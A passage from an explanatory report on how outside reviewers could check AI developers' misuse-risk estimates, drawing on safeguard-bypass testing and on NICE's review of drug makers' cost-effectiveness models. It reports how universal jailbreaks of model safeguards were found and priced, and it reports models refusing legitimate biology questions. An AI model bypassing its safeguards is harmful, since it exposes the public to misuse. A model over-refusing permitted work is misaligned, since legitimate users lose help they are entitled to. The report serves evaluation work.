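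Clymer and colleagues also simulate a sudden safeguard failure after release. Attempts start at random times, and on a chosen date someone publishes a universal bypass, a method that gets past the safeguards for many kinds of harmful requests. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to cross the threshold because attackers need time to use the extra help. The developer plans to respond within one month, so it has two months to spare.

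The simulation assumes that the bypass doesn't change the number or timing of attempts, which is optimistic if news of it attracts attackers. Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that a month would be too slow if a bypass let someone cause large-scale harm within days. In the worked example, the expected total for the year would reach the tolerance line about 86 days after a complete failure if the other inputs were at their base-case values. Accounting for uncertainty in those inputs shortens this to the 25 days calculated earlier. Neither figure includes the time that attempts take.

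The printed pseudo-code for the simulation has an error in the opposite direction. When the safeguards fail, it counts an attacker's earlier progress twice, so the chance of success doubles at that moment. If the working code does the same, the three-month margin is too short.

### What safeguard tests have measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long experts take to find a universal bypass. By December 2025 it had found one in every system whose safeguards it had tested, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. But for biological misuse, the time needed rose about 40-fold between two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies says it rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours. He also reports that a bypass took 5 hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable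 models were not much harder to bypass, and he attributes the gains to investment in safeguards. A reviewer therefore shouldn't assume that a developer's next model will be as well protected.

A 40-fold increase in expert time can't be converted directly into efficacy. If the 30-day delay in the invented example were a single working day, efficacy against an attacker who gives up after 100 days would be only 1.5%. Real novices would probably take much longer than experts, and the developer might ban them or fix the weakness before they succeed. AISI also cautions that a model's answer may be wrong or too difficult for a novice to use. However, in February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique for finding universal bypasses in the best-defended systems, so expert hours may now overstate the effort required.

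Other testers measure how much an attacker would have to spend to bypass safeguards reliably. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports this cost for four leading models' safeguards against chemical, biological and cyber misuse. The costs differed more than a hundredfold. Two models' safeguards could be bypassed for under $300 each. The other two withstood every attack, with no universal bypass found below an estimated $14,000. That is a good result, but it doesn't rule out a bypass within the budget of Clymer and colleagues' novice, who can have up to $30,000.

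The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the AI testing company Gray Swan, reports the chance that an attempt to bypass a model's safeguards succeeds. For three models tested in November 2026, the chance was between 2.9% and 6.2% for biological misuse. Gray Swan also reports that 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts in its public competitions, and that 2.8% of those attempts succeeded. Only 26% of the participants ever succeeded, although the average participant made more than 1,200 attempts. Unless most of the others barely tried, success depends heavily on skill, so an average rate per attempt doesn't describe a skilled attacker or a typical one.

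*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a technical report from the research centre GovAI, finds that evaluations mostly cover safeguards on the model itself and neglect access controls and monitoring after release. These omissions could make the safeguards look less effective than they are. But the same model may have weaker safeguards in another product, so the report recommends a separate assessment for each major way of offering the model.

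None of these results measures the share of added risk that safeguards remove. The Forecasting Research Institute's survey gives a rough estimate from expert opinion. In its scenario where AI helps non-experts make influenza virus, the median forecasts imply that safeguards would cut the added yearly risk of an epidemic from 0.95 to 0.1 percentage points, an efficacy of about 89%. This figure is crude because it comes from subtracting medians, and part of the reduction is due to DNA screening. Using 89% would raise the worked example's estimate from 0.00008 to about 0.0004.

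### Where optimism enters

The most common mistake is probably treating a block rate on known requests as a reduction in harm. Three days after Claude Fable 5 was released in June 2026, the US government imposed export controls because of a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed its cyber safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then trained a filter that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases. That figure describes a technique Anthropic already knew about. If 10% of attempts used a new technique that the filter missed completely, and the rest used the known one, about 11% of attempts would get through (0.9 × 1% + 10%).

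The same case shows that a bypass may do little harm. Anthropic found that several less capable models could perform the tasks in the report, so the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. Both points support the argument in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift* (Mahato, 2026) that refusal rates do not measure what information remains in the answers people receive.

Developers can also multiply the miss rates of safeguard layers as if the layers were independent. Mahato tested extra filters on top of hosted AI models and measured how much more often each combination intervened on risky biology questions than on matched harmless ones. Two of six combinations passed his test, but both used the same Claude Opus model, whose own refusals produced a difference of 55.3 percentage points. The extra filters changed that difference by −4.3 and 0 points, so the passes did not show that the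 filters helped. In the earlier example of two filters that each miss 14% of the added risk, leakage would be 14% instead of 2% if the second filter added nothing.

Testers usually have less time than a determined attacker. Suppose 20 testers each spend 40 hours looking for a bypass and find none. By the 3/n rule, that result is still compatible with a rate of one discovery every 267 hours. At that rate, an equally skilled attacker who worked for 1,000 hours would have a 98% chance of finding one. Most novices are less skilled than professional testers, but they can wait for someone else to publish a method.

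Finally, an attacker who is refused can turn to another model. AISI found in 2026 that leading models with downloadable weights performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the worked example, suppose a downloadable model without safeguards gives an uplift of 2. Attackers blocked by the developer's safeguards would use it instead, and the total would rise from 0.00208 to 0.00404 successful attacks a year. The developer's model would add 0.00004 of these, half the original estimate, but its safeguards would prevent half as many attacks as the developer had calculated.

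### The cost of too much caution

A reviewer who corrects every possible source of optimism may overestimate the risk. Clymer and colleagues make several cautious choices, such as hiring testers who are more skilled than novices and letting them try the easiest requests first. If four such choices each doubled the leakage estimate, 2% would become 32%. The worked example would then give 0.00128 attacks a year, and the developer would withhold a model whose risk was well below the tolerance line.

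Overly strict safeguards also make models less useful to legitimate users. Mahato found that two Claude models refused about a third of legitimate biology questions in one test, while two models from other developers refused none. Anthropic acknowledged when it launched Fable 5 that the safeguards were "stricter than would be ideal". Two months later, it cut the number of biology queries diverted to a less capable model by about 85%, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). A reviewer would want to know how much leakage changed as a result.

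Clymer and colleagues agree that overly conservative evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily. They suggest ways to make the tests more realistic, at the price of more work:

- Let the number of useful requests a day vary during an attempt.
- Penalise testers for submitting wrong answers, since acting on one would set a real attacker back.
- Make testers send requests in the order a real attacker would need them.

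They also think an uncertain model is generally better than none, and call for evaluations that are reliable without being highly conservative. Until such evaluations exist, a developer can publish its best estimate of leakage and state separately how much each cautious choice raises it. Readers could then see that 0.00128 is a best estimate of 0.00008 multiplied by a safety margin of 16.

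## How NICE's external assessment groups examine a manufacturer's model

A company that wants England's National Health Service (NHS) to pay for a new drug must show with its own economic model that the drug is worth its price. The company has an interest in the result, as an AI developer does when it estimates the risk from its own model. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which treatments to fund, therefore gives the company's model to an external assessment group. The group is an independent team, usually from a university, that tests the model and reports to the committee that makes the decision.

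### The measure and the threshold

NICE measures benefit in quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), which combine how long people live with how well they live. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and a year at half of full health counts as 0.5. A drug's cost-effectiveness ratio is its extra cost divided by its extra QALYs, compared with the current treatment. A drug that costs £12,000 more per patient and gives 0.4 more QALYs has a ratio of £30,000 per QALY.

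NICE compares this ratio with a threshold, which serves as a tolerance line. In December 2025 it announced that the standard threshold would rise from £20,000–£30,000 to £25,000–£35,000 per QALY in April 2026. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *NICE cost-effectiveness thresholds increased as UK strikes trade deal with United States* describes this as the first formal increase since NICE was founded in 1999. The government decided on the increase, and NICE expects it to allow three to five more recommendations a year.

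The threshold is a range because committees have some discretion. Under NICE's manual (2022, updated March 2026), committees normally recommend a drug with a ratio below £25,000, and a committee that doesn't must explain which inputs or uncertainties worry it. Between £25,000 and £35,000, the committee also considers how certain the ratio is, which benefits it leaves out and how the drug affects health inequalities. Above £35,000, the company needs an increasingly strong case as the ratio rises.

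### Access, time and powers

The timetable for a single drug, according to NICE's *Developing the guidance*, runs as follows:

| Stage | Who acts | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Submit the evidence and a working model | Company | 56 days from NICE's invitation |
| Ask for clarification and extra analyses | NICE and the assessment group | 21 days from the submission |
| Reply | Company | 14 days |
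| Check the group's report for factual errors | Company | Varies |
| Comment on the report, if NICE thinks this would help | Company, patient groups and others | 28 days |
| Comment on the committee's draft, if there is one | Company, patient groups and others | 28 days |

The company must supply a working model in standard software such as Excel or R, with full access to the code. Its medical director signs a statement that the company has disclosed all the trial data relevant to the appraisal, from anywhere in the world. The company must also allow drug regulators to give NICE the data directly. In its checklist, METR asked Anthropic for a similar assurance, but it had no second source for the evidence.

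The group can change the company's model and rerun it. It also knows the confidential discounts on rival drugs. The company doesn't know them, so it has to build the model with an input for each discount. Other participants can ask for a copy of the model to test its reliability if they sign a confidentiality agreement.

The group cannot force the company to answer, but NICE can pause an appraisal or end it if the submission remains inadequate after reasonable requests. If NICE ends the appraisal, it tells the NHS that it cannot make a recommendation.

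A company may withhold prices and some unpublished data from the public papers, but not its study methods, its assumptions or the clinical opinions it relied on. Outsiders can therefore see the model's assumptions even when they cannot see every number. Anthropic's redactions left METR's readers with less information than this.

### What the group does

Kaltenthaler, Carroll and colleagues (2016), in *The use of exploratory analyses within the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence*, studied 100 appraisals completed between 2009 and 2014. At that time a group had about eight weeks for its review, and seven of the nine active groups were university teams. A companion article, Carroll, Kaltenthaler and Hill-McManus (2017), in *The type and impact of Evidence Review Group (ERG) exploratory analyses*, gives further examples. The work usually goes like this:

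1. The group looks for evidence that the company has left out. In an appraisal of aripiprazole for teenagers with schizophrenia, the company had compared its drug mainly with olanzapine, although the standard first treatment was risperidone. NICE asked the group to estimate the missing comparison.
2. It checks the code and corrects plain mistakes. One company had calculated a percentage from all the patients in a trial but applied it only to some of them. Correcting this raised the ratio by £19 per QALY.
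3. It brings the model into line with NICE's rules. The same company had incorrectly applied discounting, which gives future costs and benefits less weight than present ones. This correction added £370.
4. It questions inputs that are defensible but uncertain. The same model gave patients in a second period of remission a lower quality of life than those in the first. The group saw no reason for the difference, and removing it raised the ratio by about 11%.
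5. It changes inputs one at a time, then combines the changes it supports into a base case of its own. In an appraisal of the cancer drug trastuzumab, assuming equally frequent heart checks for two treatments put the ratio at £50,816. A set of three changes put it at £66,982.
6. It answers questions at a committee meeting, which is usually open to the public. The company can also answer questions and correct factual errors. Both leave before the committee agrees its recommendation.

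An exploratory analysis is any recalculation by the group that produces a new ratio. Of the 100 reports, 93 contained at least one. Of those 93, 89% tested matters of judgement, 48% included the group's own base case, 35% corrected errors and 18% corrected departures from NICE's rules. The errors were in models that companies had prepared for expert scrutiny, which is a good reason to ask an AI developer for its working spreadsheet as well as a description of it.

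The group can also decline to repair a model. In one appraisal, it found faults so serious that it refused to calculate the combined effect of the smaller ones, because doing so would give "misleading credibility" to the company's ratios. Reviewers of AI risk estimates need the same option. If a developer's risk chain leaves out the main route to harm, a more accurate value for N does little to improve it, and a corrected total could make the chain look sounder than it is.

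### Donanemab

Donanemab is Eli Lilly's drug for the early stages of Alzheimer's disease. NICE's *Donanemab for treating mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia caused by Alzheimer's* (2024), the slides for the committee's first meeting that July, lists a Southampton team as the assessment group. According to Pharmaceutical Technology, when NICE rejected the drug in its first draft guidance, NICE's director of medicines evaluation said the estimated cost-effectiveness ratio was five to six times the normally acceptable level. Under the threshold at the time, that implies between £100,000 and £180,000 per QALY.

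Two further committee meetings followed. By the third, NICE had reduced the remaining disagreements to four and graded each by its effect on the ratio:

| Disputed input | Lilly's response | Effect on the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| How long the drug's benefits last | Kept its assumption and offered more evidence | Large |
| Quality of life of patients' carers | Kept its assumption and offered more evidence | Large |
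| Cost of giving an infusion | Kept its assumption and offered more arguments | Large |
| Share of patients who start at each stage of the disease | Updated its assumption | Moderate |

The first dispute arose because a model has to continue beyond the end of the trial. Lilly offered results from an extension of its trial, comparing participants with patients from outside the trial. The infusion cost was no easier to settle. For the second meeting, NICE recorded a revised figure of £432 from NHS England, which had assumed that an infusion would cost the same as a COVID-19 antibody infusion. NHS England also warned against focusing on a single part of the cost.

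Lilly also adopted the group's source for the risk of death at each stage of the disease, while maintaining that the source had serious limitations. It said in its papers for NICE that it did this to move towards a ratio that everyone could use for the decision. An AI developer could likewise recalculate its estimate with the reviewer's value and record its objection beside the result.

In June 2025 NICE issued final draft guidance that did not recommend donanemab. Eli Lilly appealed, arguing that the committee had not adequately explained how it had treated carers' quality of life or why it had rejected the company's infusion costs. The company also objected to how the committee had relied on the group's criticisms. After the appeal, NICE accepted that it needed to consider parts of the cost-effectiveness evidence further. NICE invited more information on donanemab and a similar drug, lecanemab,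 according to Newswav's *NHS watchdog to review evidence on two pioneering Alzheimer's drugs*.

The appeal reopened the case and showed that a reviewer has to explain why one input is better than another, in enough detail for the company to answer. It did not establish that Lilly's numbers were right. NICE confirms that the new threshold also applies to appraisals already under way, but the increase of £5,000 per QALY is small compared with the gap in the first draft.

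### The arithmetic of a review

NICE often withholds exact ratios because readers could use them to work out confidential discounts. An older appraisal shows more of the arithmetic. It concerned pemetrexed, a lung-cancer drug also made by Lilly, and Kaltenthaler and colleagues quote several of the group's results:

| Change to the company's model | Ratio, £ per QALY | Difference from the company's ratio |
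|---|---|---|
| None | 33,732 | – |
| Correct the share of patients who receive each later drug | 33,817 | +85 |
| Stop discounting some later costs and benefits twice | 32,091 | −1,641 |
| Count costs and survival throughout each period, not at fixed points | 34,860 | +1,128 |
| Make all of the group's changes together | 47,239 | +13,507 |

The second correction helped the company, and the three together would leave the ratio close to where it started, so a reviewer who had only looked for mistakes would have missed almost all of the increase. Most of the increase came from two other changes. The group removed the company's assumed limit on how many cycles of treatment a patient could receive, which had kept the drug's cost down. It also replaced the quality-of-life values with ones based on the side effects seen in the trial.

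NICE still recommended pemetrexed in 2010, under a rule that allowed higher ratios for drugs that extend the lives of patients near the end of life. Committees in the study recommended 17 of the 36 drugs whose final ratio they judged to be above £30,000. That rule explains only some of these recommendations.

### Evidence that the review matters

Kaltenthaler and colleagues examined more than 400 documents, including confidential versions of the groups' reports, to find out whether exploratory analyses affected decisions. They counted an analysis as influential if the committee cited it, or its ratio, in connection with the recommendation.

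| | Draft guidance | Final guidance |
|---|---|---|
| At least one analysis clearly influenced the recommendation | 55 of 76 (72%) | 44 of 93 (47%) |
| Committee preferred the group's ratio | 29 of 81 (36%) | 27 of 100 (27%) |
| Committee preferred the company's ratio | 9 of 81 (11%) | 23 of 100 (23%) |

In the remaining appraisals, the committee used ratios from both, named no preferred ratio or did not make the source clear. The groups' influence fell between the draft and the final guidance because companies responded with new analyses and lower prices. Of the 67 drugs with a negative draft, 39 (58%) were later recommended. Kaltenthaler and colleagues give this share as 48%, but they divide by all 81 drafts, including the 14 that were already positive. In 23 cases the company proposed a discount scheme after the draft, and 15 of those drugs were then recommended.

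In the appraisal of rivaroxaban, a drug that prevents strokes, estimates ranged well above and below the company's ratio of £18,883. The group's 21 analyses of the main comparison produced ratios of up to £62,568, which the committee at first accepted as the upper end. After more work by the company, the committee settled on a range of £2,870 to £29,500 and judged the drug good value. Carroll and colleagues call this typical of how groups present committees with many ratios instead of a single rival figure.

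The study cannot show that the groups' ratios were more accurate than the companies', because nobody later measured the true ratios. It also doesn't report how far the analyses moved a ratio on average. A citation in the guidance is only indirect evidence of influence, because a committee might have reached the same decision anyway. Two of the groups under study, at Sheffield and York, collected the data. They had written nearly a third of the reports, although neither assessed its own.

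The choice of group may matter too. The average number of analyses per report ranged from 2.3 at one group to 11.4 at another. Kaltenthaler and colleagues did not adjust for how difficult the drugs were to assess, which may explain some of this difference. But a developer whose estimate passes one group's review could have faced a much more thorough review from another.

The ABPI, the drug industry's trade body, more recently found that the ratio used for the decision was closer to the group's than to the company's in 55% of topics in 2023–24 and 70% in 2024–25. The ABPI has an interest in portraying NICE as strict, but its figures are consistent with the earlier study.

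There is also evidence that sponsors' analyses tend to favour their products. Feng Xie and Ting Zhou (2022) analysed 8,192 published cost-effectiveness studies from a registry, about 30% of them industry-sponsored. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, they found that sponsored studies had about twice the odds of reporting a cost-effectiveness ratio below $50,000 per QALY. Among studies in which the treatment cost more and worked better, ratios in the sponsored studies were 33% lower on average.

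This is an association, and bias in the models is only one possible cause. Companies may choose to pay for studies of drugs that are good value, or may leave unfavourable results unpublished. The registry also covers published articles, not the models that companies submit to NICE. Even if bias explained the whole difference, a 33% reduction would be modest compared with the factor of 12.5 between the worked example and its tolerance line. But drug models start from trial results, which limit how far an analyst can move the inputs, and the limits on AI misuse estimates are much weaker.

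### A cumulative table for the worked example

A reviewer can present changes to a risk chain in the same way. Suppose a reviewer of the AI developer's estimate disagrees with three inputs, for the invented reasons in this table:

| Change | Reviewer's reason | Added attacks a year, this change alone | Added attacks a year, with the changes above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.00008 | 0.00008 |
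| Safeguard efficacy (e) from 98% to 90% | Testers with a month to prepare got through more often than those with a week | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| Attempts a year (N) from 2 to 4 | Police files contain plots that never became public | 0.00016 | 0.0008 |
| Uplift (U) from 3 to 4 | The uplift trial used an older model | 0.00012 | 0.0012 |

No single change or pair of changes reaches the tolerance line of 0.001, but all three together cross it, even though each new value lies well inside the developer's published range.

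The size of each step in the last column depends on the order of the changes. Uplift seems to push the estimate over the threshold only because it comes last. If the reviewer started with uplift and ended with safeguard efficacy, the final step would take the estimate from 0.00024 to 0.0012, and safeguard efficacy would seem responsible instead. The ratios avoid this problem because the three changes multiply the base case by 5, 2 and 1.5 in any order.

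The table also shows that the developer can bring the estimate back below the line by successfully defending any one of its three inputs. The result is 0.0008 if it defends its uplift figure, 0.0006 if it defends the number of attempts, and 0.00024 if it defends its safeguards. A hearing could therefore begin with whichever input has the best evidence, and might not need to settle the other two.

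Changes that favour the developer also belong in the table. The corrected discounting in the pemetrexed model, for example, favoured the manufacturer. If the reviewer also found that an attempt's chance of success without AI (p) was 0.0008 instead of 0.001, the total would fall to 0.00096, just below the line. A reviewer who looked only for optimistic inputs would miss this and conclude that the total was above the line.

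The table starts from the base case, as the developer's headline figure does. If the developer reported the expected frequency of 0.00061 instead, doubling the number of attempts would be enough to cross the line. The reviewer and developer should therefore agree on which figure to compare with the line before the reviewer changes any inputs.

### What does not transfer to AI

A drug company usually has trial results that compare its drug with another treatment, and much of its model extends those results over a longer period. Nobody can run a trial of mass-casualty attacks, and uplift trials and safeguard tests are only a partial substitute. Almost every change a reviewer made to an AI risk model would therefore be what Kaltenthaler and colleagues call a matter of judgement. The reviewer would also have fewer facts to settle disputes with. Even with trial data, the committee and Lilly could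 not agree on donanemab after three meetings.

NICE can apply one threshold to a cancer drug and an asthma inhaler because it measures the benefits of both in QALYs. AI developers' safety frameworks have no common unit, so a reviewer may have to choose which outcome to measure before checking the calculation.

NICE also sets rules for what a model should contain, including which treatments to compare and how to discount future costs and health effects, and it provides a template for the submission. A group can therefore point to a breach of the rules without having to win an argument about method. AI risk modelling has no such agreed rules. If a reviewer has to reconstruct the risk chain from a prose report, the developer can reply that the reviewer got it wrong. SaferAI's four factors could become a standard format, but they leave out safeguards.

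The most important difference is that NICE stands between the seller and a very large buyer. When NICE recommends a drug, the NHS normally has to make funding available within three months. A company that withholds its model gives up that guarantee, and one with an unconvincing model may have to lower its price. The company pays NICE a fee but does not hire the group that reviews its work.

AI developers can usually release a model without an outside reviewer's agreement, and under the White House Accord they hire their own auditors. The US government restricted Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, but in response to a reported bypass rather than a review of Anthropic's risk estimate. A government could come closer to NICE's position as a customer, by refusing to buy access to an AI model until the developer had given a working risk model to a reviewer the government had chosen and paid.
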